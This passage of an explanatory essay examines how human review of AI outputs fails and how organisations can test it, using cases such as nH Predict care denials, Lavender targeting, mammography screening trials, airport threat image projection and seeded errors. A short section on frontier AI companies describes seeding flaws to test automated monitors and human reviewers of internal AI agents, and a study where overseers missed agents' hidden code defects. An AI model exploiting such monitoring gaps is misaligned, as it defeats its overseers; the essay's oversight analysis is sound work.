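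Detroit's settlement with Williams forbids police from arresting someone solely because of a facial-recognition result, or from going straight from such a result to a line-up without other reliable evidence. The line-up rule does more than another printed warning could, because it prevents police from putting someone in a line-up on the software's guess alone and then treating a witness's choice of that person as separate evidence.

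### A forecast with a target attached

nH Predict is a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages such care for private Medicare plans and that a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary bought in 2020. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in a newsletter critical of insurers, describes how the tool compares each new patient with a database of about six million others. An estimate of 20 days could help a family and a nursing home plan for the patient's return. UnitedHealth has called the tool merely "a guide", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* documents.

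The health news outlet STAT reported that managers had turned this guide into a target. Case managers first had to keep stays within 3% of the projected days, and later within 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). When employees argued that a patient needed longer, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. STAT's Online Journalism Awards entry, *Denied by AI*, describes the 1% figure as an overall target and says employees who didn't keep close to the predictions risked losing their jobs.

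An overall target leaves little slack, even though it sounds more flexible than a limit for each patient. If 100 patients are each projected to stay 20 days, the total is 2,000 days, and a one per cent allowance is 20 days. One patient who develops an infection and stays 20 days longer than predicted uses all of it. After that, each extra day for one patient has to come out of another's stay. The target would make the estimate work like a command, even if the display still read "estimated stay: 20 days" and looked like analysis.

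The lawsuit over nH Predict is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealthcare covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days. His family disagreed with the decision to end coverage and paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023, alleging that the company had used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny coverage.

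UnitedHealth gives a very different account in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). UnitedHealth says care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, may approve care but not deny it. Coordinators who can't establish that care is medically necessary refer the case to a physician, who reviews the patient's clinical information and decides. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 physician reviewers, who train for eight to twelve weeks when they join.

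Requiring a doctor for the decision most likely to hurt the patient is sensible in principle, but coordinators choose which cases to refer, and a target like the one STAT described would give them a reason to refer patients who stay past the projected date. The physician would then see a case that a colleague had already marked as doubtful, partly because of the forecast.

The 90% error rate that critics often attribute to nH Predict comes from the plaintiffs, who allege that about 90% of denials were overturned when patients appealed, but that only about 0.2% of patients did. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so we can't infer from the appeals how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

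*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), has better figures on a related kind of decision. It examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. naviHealth denied 14% of the requests it handled, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials that patients appealed. Across all 19 insurers in the review, patients appealed 18% of denials and won 95% of those appeals, so naviHealth's reversal rate wasn't unusual. The figures are strong evidence of poor initial reviews, but they are weak evidence about the algorithm because the report doesn't attribute any of the decisions to nH Predict. They also concern admission, whereas Lokken's case was about how long he could stay.

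UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, according to a Senate staff report, *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), cited in Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*. The rate rose while insurers were investing in predictive tools, so a connection is plausible but not proven. In a July 2026 letter, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) noted that insurers had insisted only people could make final denials, but that the staff had documented ways in which employees may have been under pressure to follow the tools. They asked whether UnitedHealthcare still bars AI from making final denials, and what it has done since October 2025 to keep predictive tools from unduly influencing clinicians.

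The suit hasn't yet reached its central question, whether UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to decide coverage. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed five of the seven claims but let two contract claims proceed. Those depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge told the company to hand over documents on the tool's design goals, staff incentives and the work of its internal AI Review Board. She also let the plaintiffs seek evidence on whether the tool's designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, but she refused them the source code and left the coverage question for later.

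In its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, UnitedHealth Group called the central allegation false and noted that lawyers had not yet questioned any witnesses under oath about the facts. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to submit expert evidence on whether the case can proceed as a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

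### Targets by the thousand

Too much AI output can make human review cursory even when staff have no target to meet. *'Lavender'*, Yuval Abraham's 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of an AI system used in Gaza. They said the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officers also believed that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

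At that speed, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The Israeli military rejected this account, describing Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and maintaining that analysts examine each target independently. The officers are anonymous and outsiders can't inspect the system, so the disagreement remains unresolved. Both sides agree that people made the final decisions, but they disagree about how much those people looked at first.

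The United States Army has openly pursued speed. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven Smart System, software that combines battlefield data, with the goal of making 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. About 20 people could do work that had occupied more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If all 20 did nothing but decide, each would have 72 seconds per decision, which may be enough time to dismiss a rock that looks like a truck but not to find out who is inside a house.

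Suppose a benefits office's software lists conflicting entries in 1,000 files, and the office has time to investigate only 50. Each item on the list may be accurate and easy to check, but if staff start at the top, the order of the list determines who gets investigated. To keep the software from determining this, the office would have to select the 50 at random or by a published rule that a person has approved.

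### Does confinement waste accurate systems?

The objection to confining AI to analysis is that good recommendations help people. An AI that flagged every severe heart-valve case in the Arkansas trial would have been less useful if it had only displayed measurements, since the cardiologists already had measurements and still missed a fifth of those cases. In such a setting, this restriction can lead to deaths, even if it is meant as a precaution.

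Whether confining the AI to analysis reduces errors overall depends on how often the AI fails badly. Suppose the benefits office makes 500 wrong decisions in an ordinary month if its caseworkers sign every label, and 700 if they decide for themselves with the AI's analysis. Then a change in the law makes many labels wrong, and in that month the office makes 3,000 wrong decisions with labels and 1,000 with analysis. Confinement adds 200 errors in each ordinary month and prevents 2,000 in the bad one, so the totals are equal if there is one bad month for every ten ordinary ones. Labels lead to fewer errors if bad months are rarer, or if the office notices the failure within a few days and switches the labels off. Confinement looks better if the errors in bad months do more harm, for example because they are mostly wrongful refusals.

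These numbers are invented, but an organisation could measure the real ones. It could reasonably lift a system's restriction to analysis in two cases. The system's outputs might become checkable, for example because the developer adds page references. Or a trial might show that people make better decisions with its recommendations than with its analysis alone. Comparing the recommendations only with unaided staff would not be enough, because any improvement might come entirely from the evidence the AI had gathered.

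The trial should also match the staff, time limits and kinds of cases found in practice. It should count rare groups such as foster carers separately and include the conditions in which the system is likely to fail. The Swedish breast-screening trial shows that such evidence can be gathered. Its AI did more than analyse images, because its risk scores helped determine whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. The trial's results are a good reason to allow that particular use.

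An office could also allow a system to give only one kind of output. It might permit "pay" labels but not "refuse" labels, much as UnitedHealth says its coordinators may approve care but not deny it. But if the AI approves 7,000 claims and sends the other 3,000 to caseworkers without a label, the caseworkers will soon learn that a missing label means the AI wouldn't approve the claim. The office could hide this by removing the labels from 3,000 randomly chosen approved claims and mixing them in, so that caseworkers couldn't tell whether the AI had approved an unlabelled claim. That would double the number of claims people have to read, and a manager trying to save money would be tempted to drop the safeguard.

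## Which safeguards work alongside the human reviewer?

Training and cognitive forcing are meant to make the reviewer better at her job. Other safeguards keep errors from reaching her or give someone else a chance to catch the errors she misses. At the benefits office, these safeguards can start before the AI opens a claim and continue after the claimant receives a letter.

### Keeping some claims away from the AI

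The simplest safeguard is a list of cases the AI may not handle because they differ from the ones it was tested on. In the earlier example, foster carers filed only 100 of the office's 10,000 monthly claims, but the AI gave those claims 60 of its 500 wrong labels. Sending these claims straight to a caseworker would remove 12% of the wrong labels and only 1% of the AI's work. The caseworker will make mistakes too, but she would have to get more than 60 of the 100 claims wrong to do worse than the AI.

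Such a list covers only the groups somebody thought of, and it depends on what the file contains, so a foster carer who doesn't mention fostering on the form will get a label like everyone else. Ordinary cases can also change. Google ran its mammography AI at 12 British screening sites without letting it affect anyone's care, and found that the new images differed enough from the test data to require a different threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

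### Abstaining when confidence is low

In abstention, which researchers also call deferral, a system withholds its output on a doubtful case and leaves it to a person. Abstention addresses errors that the system's confidence score can predict.

To set this up, the benefits office takes several thousand past claims that the developer didn't use for training, and has experts establish the right answer for each. It runs the AI on half of these held-out claims, sorts the labels by confidence, and looks for the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate acceptable:

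error rate above the threshold = wrong labels above it ÷ all labels above it

The office then tests the threshold on the other half, because a threshold usually looks best on the data used to choose it. In live use, the AI labels only the claims that reach the threshold, and caseworkers assess the rest from scratch. Over a month, the results might look like this:

| AI's confidence | Claims | Wrong labels | Share correct |
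|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 6,000 | 60 | 99% |
| 95% to 99% | 2,000 | 60 | 97% |
| 80% to 95% | 1,200 | 120 | 90% |
| Below 80% | 800 | 260 | 67.5% |

If the office accepts an error rate of up to 2%, it can set the threshold at 95%. The AI then labels 8,000 claims and gets 120 wrong, or 1.5%. The other 2,000 claims, which include 380 of the 500 errors, go to caseworkers.

The confidence scores also have to be calibrated, meaning labels with 97% confidence are right about 97% of the time. The office can check this by comparing the first and last columns, and this system passes. But 60 of its most confident labels are still wrong, and abstention lets them through because the system is confident in them.

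Good calibration on average can also hide a group on which the system does badly. Suppose 50 of the foster carers' claims are in the top row and the AI gets 30 of them wrong. That row is still 99% correct, although a coin toss would do better on those 50 claims. A change in the law is even harder to detect by checking calibration, because the held-out claims all predate it. The system may apply the old rule with full confidence and still be marked correct on those claims.

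RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a test of abstention on 41,469 past mammograms by researchers at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. They divided the women into two equal groups, chose thresholds on one and tested them on the other. Since neural networks tend to be overconfident, the researchers had the AI estimate its uncertainty separately from the probability of cancer. It was certain about 38% of the examinations, and letting it decide those alone left recall and cancer detection rates almost unchanged. Its score for separating cancers from healthy cases, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.96 when it was certain and 0.87 when it was not.

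The AI would have confidently cleared one 52-year-old woman whose cancer the original screening had found. One of her two radiologists had also seen nothing wrong, but the other had seen a problem, and arbitration led to a recall. If the AI had decided alone, no radiologist would have looked at her images. One such miss in roughly 20,000 examinations is a good result, although the test used old images from one Dutch city and affected nobody's treatment.

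A system called CoDoC learns when to rely on the AI's output and when to rely on the clinicians' judgment. On British mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, according to *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (2023). This test also used past data, and Google DeepMind (2023), one of CoDoC's developers, called the medical settings "hypothetical".

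### Deferral in German clinics

Radiologists have used deferral on real patients in Germany's breast-screening programme. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 2025). Two radiologists normally read each examination independently. Each radiologist could choose to use an AI system that tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" and left most of the others untagged.

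For about the most suspicious 1.5% of cases, the system gave the radiologist no output until she had reached her own verdict. If she judged the images normal, an alert then showed her where to look again. An earlier simulation, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, also sent suspicious and uncertain cases to the radiologist without showing her the AI's classification.

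At least one radiologist used the AI to read the images of 260,739 women, and 2,233 of these examinations produced an alert on screen. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers in examinations that the AI had tagged as normal. The study couldn't establish how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled women at about the same rate. This comparison is weaker than one from a randomised trial, because the radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used it for the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the harder ones. The adjustment was meant to correct for this. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the system.

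The 20 cancers came from 154,891 examinations tagged as normal. Reading each of these once, at the average of 39 seconds, would take about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours per cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that if nobody had read these examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with the 17.6% they observed.

A Spanish trial of 31,000 women tested letting radiologists skip low-risk examinations. The AI cleared about 70% of examinations by itself, and two radiologists read the rest with its help, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The abstract on cancer.fr (2026) reports that radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and detected cancers rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. Recalls also rose by 14.8%, which was more than the trial's margin allowed. Under the AI strategy, only women whose examinations were read by radiologists could be recalled,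 so the extra recalls reflect how radiologists and AI worked together and are not evidence about cancers in the unread group.

### A second, independent reader

A second reader can catch a mistake that the first made through tiredness or inattention. She is less likely to catch it if she knows the first reader's answer, because she may accept it for the same reasons that people accept an AI's. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* notes that screening programmes differ substantially in what they let readers share. The term "double reading" therefore doesn't guarantee two independent opinions.

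AI can serve as an extra reader that prompts another look without influencing the original readings. In the British study reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people read each mammogram and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's output. If they cleared a woman whom the AI would have recalled, two or three senior readers reviewed the mammogram with the AI's marks on the image.

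The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD replaced one of two radiologists with an AI. One radiologist with the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists did (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The review averages the effects from this trial, MASAI and a Korean study, but advises against using that average because the three studies were designed to answer different questions. A hospital that uses the same kind of software as MASAI in a different role shouldn't expect MASAI's results.

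### What made MASAI work

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they turned on the AI's marks on the image only at the end of their reading. Radiologists always decided whether to recall a woman.

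They found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the group that had standard double reading. The number of women recalled without having cancer was almost the same, at 772 and 765.

Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are found between a clear screening and the next one due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 without it (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

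This makes it unlikely that AI increased interval cancers by 20% or more, the limit the researchers had set in advance. It doesn't show that AI reduced them, since the difference could easily be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced fewer missed cancers, which is true of the raw counts (82 with AI and 93 without) but claims more than the statistics support.

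Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so for the AI group it is 338 ÷ (338 + 82). That group had 65 more known cancers, although the trial had assigned women at random. The AI probably helped radiologists find cancers that would otherwise have come to light at a later screening, or never. Finding a dangerous cancer early can save a woman's life, but finding a harmless one leads to needless treatment, and two years of follow-up isn't enough to fully tell them apart. The AI group had no more of the lowest-grade early growths than the other group, which is reassuring.

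MASAI probably worked better than many laboratory experiments because a radiologist still read every mammogram and could catch even the AI's most confident errors. Second readers focused on the images most likely to show cancer. Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the risk scores to make them more alert when cancer was likely and less prone to false alarms when it wasn't. This may have partly offset the tendency to miss rare targets.

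The radiologists also kept using their own judgement. They were told to recall women with the very highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Eleven of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year, and follow-up tests on recalled women showed them whether they had been right. The increase in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. The researchers suggest this difference may be partly because radiologists learned to work with the AI.

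The trial tested all of these features together, so it can't show which ones mattered. It also used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, in a part of Sweden where radiologists recall few women.

### Caps on caseload and minimum review time

Limiting each reviewer's caseload prevents review from becoming a formality when the system works faster than people. The benefits office's 20 caseworkers work a total of 3,200 hours a month. Suppose they need 45 minutes to assess a claim from scratch. With the abstention threshold at 95%, the 2,000 unlabelled claims take 1,500 hours, which leaves about 13 minutes for each labelled claim. Raising the threshold to 99% would halve the number of confident errors, but the 4,000 unlabelled claims would then take 3,000 hours, leaving two minutes for each labelled claim.

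Naito (2026), in *The Supervision Paradox*, proposes hard caps on daily caseload, a ban on approving cases in batches, and regular changes of task. Naito argues that training and software can't raise the limit on human attention much, and that people who read a lot of AI text gradually adjust their sense of what looks normal. The paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and because it is theoretical, it doesn't show where a cap should be. It also excludes work where people can verify results statistically, so MASAI's success with fewer readings doesn't refute its argument.

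A minimum time per case ensures only that the file stays open, and it can waste time on easy cases. The German radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal, 30 seconds on those without a tag, and 99 seconds on those with a safety alert. A 30-second minimum would have nearly doubled the typical time on the images least likely to show cancer. A cap on the total caseload lets reviewers decide where to spend their time, but it can fail if managers clear the resulting backlog by lowering the confidence threshold or letting some claims skip review.

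### Stopping the system and working without it

Overriding a single label doesn't fix a fault that affects thousands of them. Langer and colleagues list the stop button separately from human approval of individual outputs. If a change in the law raises the office's monthly errors from 500 to 3,000, as in the earlier example, the office makes 125 extra errors on each of the month's 20 working days. Stopping the labels after three days would limit the extra errors to 375.

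A stop button is useless if nobody notices the fault, and most physicians in the heart-sound experiment didn't. Staff may also hesitate to use it if they expect to be blamed for delays. The office could let any caseworker pause the labels for one type of claim and require a manager to justify restarting them. The office would still need measurements that reveal faults, because individual caseworkers see too few of their own errors.

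An office can realistically stop using an AI system only if its staff can do the work without it. When the software in MASAI failed to analyse 342 mammograms, those women received standard double reading, which radiologists were already doing for the other half of the trial. A clinic that adopted the system and then cut its radiologists' hours by 44% would lack that spare capacity, and during an outage its staff would have to do roughly 79% more readings than they were used to.

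At 45 minutes per claim, the benefits office could assess only about 4,270 of its 10,000 monthly claims by hand. It needs to decide in advance which claims to assess first and whether existing payments continue in the meantime. Caseworkers also need to remember how to assess a claim. If the office always kept 500 claims a month away from the AI, each caseworker would assess 25 by hand, which would give new staff some chance to learn.

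### Notice and appeal

An appeal lets a claimant point out an error that everyone in the office has missed, because she may know something that isn't in the file. She can do this only if the notice tells her what the decision relied on. A letter that says "your income exceeds the limit" gives her little she can check. If the letter says the office counted €2,140 for March, she can send the receipt showing that part of this was repaid travel expenses.

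Many people never appeal. Suppose 200 of the benefits office's 500 errors are wrongful refusals. If claimants appeal 18% of them and win 95% of those appeals, as patients did with the nursing-facility denials, appeals would correct about 34 and leave 166. The number corrected could be higher because wrongly refused claimants have more reason to appeal, or lower if illness or fear of officials stops them. Few people will appeal a payment they shouldn't have received.

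A claimant who wins an appeal after six months may already have lost her home, so the office might keep paying her until it decides her case. The person who hears the appeal should assess the evidence before seeing the AI's label or the first caseworker's decision.

### How many errors get past every check?

Suppose three checks follow the AI's label, and each catches 80% of the errors that reach it. If the checks are independent, the 500 monthly errors fall to 100, then 20, then 4:

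500 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4

Now suppose one error in ten is invisible to all three checks, perhaps because the decisive document never reached the file. Each check would still catch 80% of the original 500 if it worked alone, so its measured performance is the same. But all 400 of those catches come from the 450 visible errors, which means that it misses one visible error in nine:

50 + 450 × (1/9)³ ≈ 51

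About 51 wrong decisions get through, nearly 13 times as many as before. A fourth check with the same blind spot would stop only about one more error every two months.

Similarly, an AI for reading mammograms did much worse on the cancers that radiologists had missed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares two versions of the AI on Norwegian data. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which screening had not found, the share was about 45% with both versions. Some of those cancers may not have been visible at the time, so not all of the gap reflects a shared blind spot.

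Checks can miss the same errors because they rely on the same data, display or incentives. Two caseworkers and a manager who read the same incomplete file will miss the same facts. If all three see "refuse" at the top of the screen, the label can influence each of them. And if the office judges all three by how many claims they close, none has much reason to phone the claimant.

A weaker check that uses different evidence can therefore stop more errors than a stronger one that uses the same evidence as the other checks. Suppose the office replaces its third check with a phone call to the claimant that catches only half of the visible errors and half of the invisible ones. About 28 errors would then get through instead of 51.

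Extra checks also raise false alarms. If three independent checks each flag 2% of the 9,500 correct labels, about 559 correct labels will be flagged at least once. An office that reversed every flagged label would create more wrong decisions than the AI did. In German breast screening, a case that a radiologist finds suspicious goes to a consensus conference before anyone recalls the woman. The benefits office could similarly have caseworkers make a fresh assessment of each flagged claim, provided it leaves them enough time.

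## How can an organisation tell whether its safeguards still work?

The override rate, the share of the AI's outputs that operators change, is the easiest figure to collect because the software usually records it already. On its own it is almost useless. Suppose the benefits office's caseworkers override 1% of labels, or 100 out of 10,000. The AI may have made 100 errors, and careful caseworkers caught 80 of them while overriding 20 correct labels. Or it may have made 500 errors, and tired caseworkers overrode 100 labels more or less at random, catching about five. The override rate is the same in both cases, but the office makes 40 wrong decisions in the first and about 590 in the second.

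*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high rate isn't proof of good oversight either. Other signs of diligence don't prove it. In a study described in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents writing code. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some than on others. Timing the caseworkers, or asking how sure they feel, could mislead the office in the same way.

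*READY or Not* (2026) recommends measuring how often human review succeeds, or stating that the figure is an assumption. To measure it, the office needs claims for which somebody already knows the right answer.

### Planting errors on purpose

A seeded error is a known wrong output that someone inserts to see whether operators catch it. The benefits office could take old claims whose correct outcome experts have confirmed, change the names and dates, attach a wrong label to each and mix them into the queue. The share of these that caseworkers override is an estimate of *h*, their catch rate. The office should also add some old claims with correct labels to estimate *f*, the rate of mistaken overrides.

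Errors planted to test reviewers have to resemble the AI's real ones. People in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught swapped digits far more often than errors they could spot only by knowing the rules, so an office that plants easy errors will overestimate how well its reviewers catch real ones. The AI's own confirmed mistakes are the best source, though they include only the kinds that somebody has found.

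AI companies have a similar problem with the staff who check their internal AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the share of seeded flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. A flaw planted at the start of the process tests all of it, including whether the monitors pass the case to a person. Researchers have tested some companies' monitors with seeded failures, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

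A seeded error must never reach a real claimant. With an invented claim, once the caseworker signs, the software reveals the test and blocks any letter or payment. Planting a wrong label on a live claim is riskier, because someone could lose money if that step failed, and the test delays the claim even if everything works. However, an invented claim has no claimant to answer when a conscientious caseworker phones, though a colleague could play the part.

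### Fake bombs at the airport

Airports have used seeded threats for years. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener suspects something, she presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it added a fake. If it did, she examines the original image without the fake. If it didn't, staff inspect the bag further. The fakes also make targets less rare, which should make screeners less likely to miss real threats.

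Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who spotted more of the fakes were also more likely to pass the covert tests, so the scores give some indication of how well screeners detect real items. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the fakes, so a screener's score probably overstates the share of real bombs they would find.

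A reliability of 0.7 required about 100 fakes per screener, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the individual. By the last half-year, a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 fakes, more than any screener saw. Scores had risen by then, which made screeners harder to tell apart. The screeners may have become better at finding threats or may have seen the same fakes too often, and the data can't separate these explanations.

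Some fake threat images are easy to recognise. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. The screeners judged 34% to contain a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seems to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener who learns to look for bad image editing can score well on the fakes and still miss a real gun.

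A forensic laboratory in Houston disguises its tests more carefully, by having quality staff submit mock cases made to look like ordinary casework. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that of 973 samples submitted from 2015 to 2018, analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests. The secrecy matters because people who know they are being tested are "likely to be hypersensitive", as the laboratory's quality director said in a Houston Forensic Science Center statement (2015). *Blind testing in firearms* also warns that announced tests may inflate accuracy. The benefits office can tell caseworkers that it plants errors, but it shouldn't tell them when, and it should keep replacing old errors with new ones.

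### How many seeded errors are enough?

Suppose the office plants 20 errors in a month and caseworkers catch 12, or 60%. With so few errors, the measured rate could differ a lot from the true rate by chance. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would include the true rate at least 95% of the time, runs from about 36% to 81%. If caseworkers catch 120 out of 200, which is also 60%, the interval is about 53% to 67%. The width shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so planting ten times as many errors makes the interval about a third as wide.

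The benefits office has enough staff time for 200 errors, which at 19 minutes each would take about 63 of its caseworkers' 3,200 hours a month. With only ten errors for each of the 20 caseworkers, the result describes the office as a whole and would be an unfair basis for disciplining anyone.

Testing is much harder for a small office. Two caseworkers handle about 1,000 claims a month, and 200 seeded errors would add a fifth to their workload. If they test themselves with 20 a month and catch every one, their usual miss rate could still be one in six. They could combine ten months of results, but a decline that began in spring might then go unnoticed until winter. It would probably be better to pool results with other offices that use the same system and plant the same errors. That would give a good estimate for the typical office, though it wouldn't show whether these two caseworkers had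 stopped reading the files.

### Checking real decisions again

Seeded errors test only for mistakes that somebody thought to plant. To find the others, the office can have someone reassess a random sample of finished claims without seeing the AI's label or the first decision. A third person settles any disagreement.

Overrides are a good place to start because there are few of them. If 61 of a sample of 100 overrides were right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 71%. That is just enough to conclude that more than half of all overrides are right, which means review helps if the mistakes it corrects and the mistakes it introduces count equally.

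Labels that caseworkers accepted take more work to check. If they accept 9,510 labels in a month and 200 are wrong, a random sample of 200 labels will contain about four errors. Reassessing the sample takes 150 hours, nearly a month's work for one person. Finding four errors gives an interval for the error rate of about 0.5% to 5%. The office would have a 5% error rate if everybody signed without reading, so it can barely distinguish good review from none with this sample. Seeded errors measure the catch rate with far less work, but blind re-review is better at finding errors nobody expected.

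*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which is about AI companies' own research, proposes recording when people discovered each defect and how severe it was. The benefits office could record whether someone found each error before the caseworker signed, between signing and sending the letter, or after the letter went out. If more errors are found only after the letter goes out, the earlier checks are probably getting worse, even if the total number of errors hasn't changed.

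Small groups such as foster carers will barely appear in a sample of 200, so the office has to sample them more heavily, then weight each group by its share of all claims when it calculates the overall error rate. It should also count wrongful refusals separately from wrong payments, since one can rise while the other falls, leaving the total unchanged.

Successful appeals are another source of known errors, and counting them takes no extra work. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that the number of appeals means little by itself, since people with good grounds may not file one. Tracking why claimants win is more useful. For example, if ten decisions are reversed in a month because the system counted repaid travel expenses as income, the reversals point to a fault that someone can fix.

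### Watching what goes in

Appeals take months, but the office can compare this month's claims and labels with those from when it tested the system. Useful measures include the share of "refuse" labels, the average confidence score and the number of empty fields. If the system normally labels 20% of 10,000 claims "refuse", chance alone should rarely move that figure by more than about 0.8 percentage points. A jump to 26% needs an explanation, though the cause may be harmless, such as a seasonal rise in applications from students who don't qualify.

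These checks can miss the effect of a change in the law because the claims and labels may look the same as before. The office therefore needs to retest the system whenever the rules or the software change, regardless of the monthly figures.

In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Santoro argues that military operators should focus on this kind of monitoring, looking for drift and anomalies in the whole system, instead of second-guessing single targeting decisions under time pressure. He is probably right that people can't reliably correct a fast system one output at a time when they have no more information than it does. But a caseworker with a payslip in front of her often has information the system lacks, and monitoring for drift doesn't help a claimant whom a stable system wrongly refuses.

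### Checklists and experiments

The EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to test this. An auditor could use a checklist that covers, for example, whether the overseer has had training and has been told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. Or the organisation could run an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time, and count how often they detect and correct bad outputs.

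Checklists are cheap, but an office can tick every box while its caseworkers catch none of the system's errors. Experiments can measure whether caseworkers catch errors, but they need specialists, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. Nobody knows how often to repeat them, or whether to do so after every software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues also worry that small businesses can't afford such studies. Another of their concerns is that auditors may accept justifications made up after the fact, since almost any arrangement could pass without concrete standards.

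They suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. That rule would miss the worst case, an office with immaculate paperwork and inattentive reviewers, because its checklist result would be clear. It would be better to use checklists for things an auditor can see, such as whether the stop button works, and always to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. Planting known errors in the cases they review would make that measurement much cheaper than a full experiment.

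### How a caseworker safeguard could fail

Avola is a decision-support tool that caseworkers in a Dutch city use to assess whether people qualify for welfare benefits. It applies rules that people wrote from the legislation, so it is not opaque in the way a neural network is. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) examined how its safeguards could fail, using a method from industrial safety engineering. The method starts with a loss to prevent, such as a wrongful refusal. It then maps who controls what and what feedback they receive, and traces how that control could fail.

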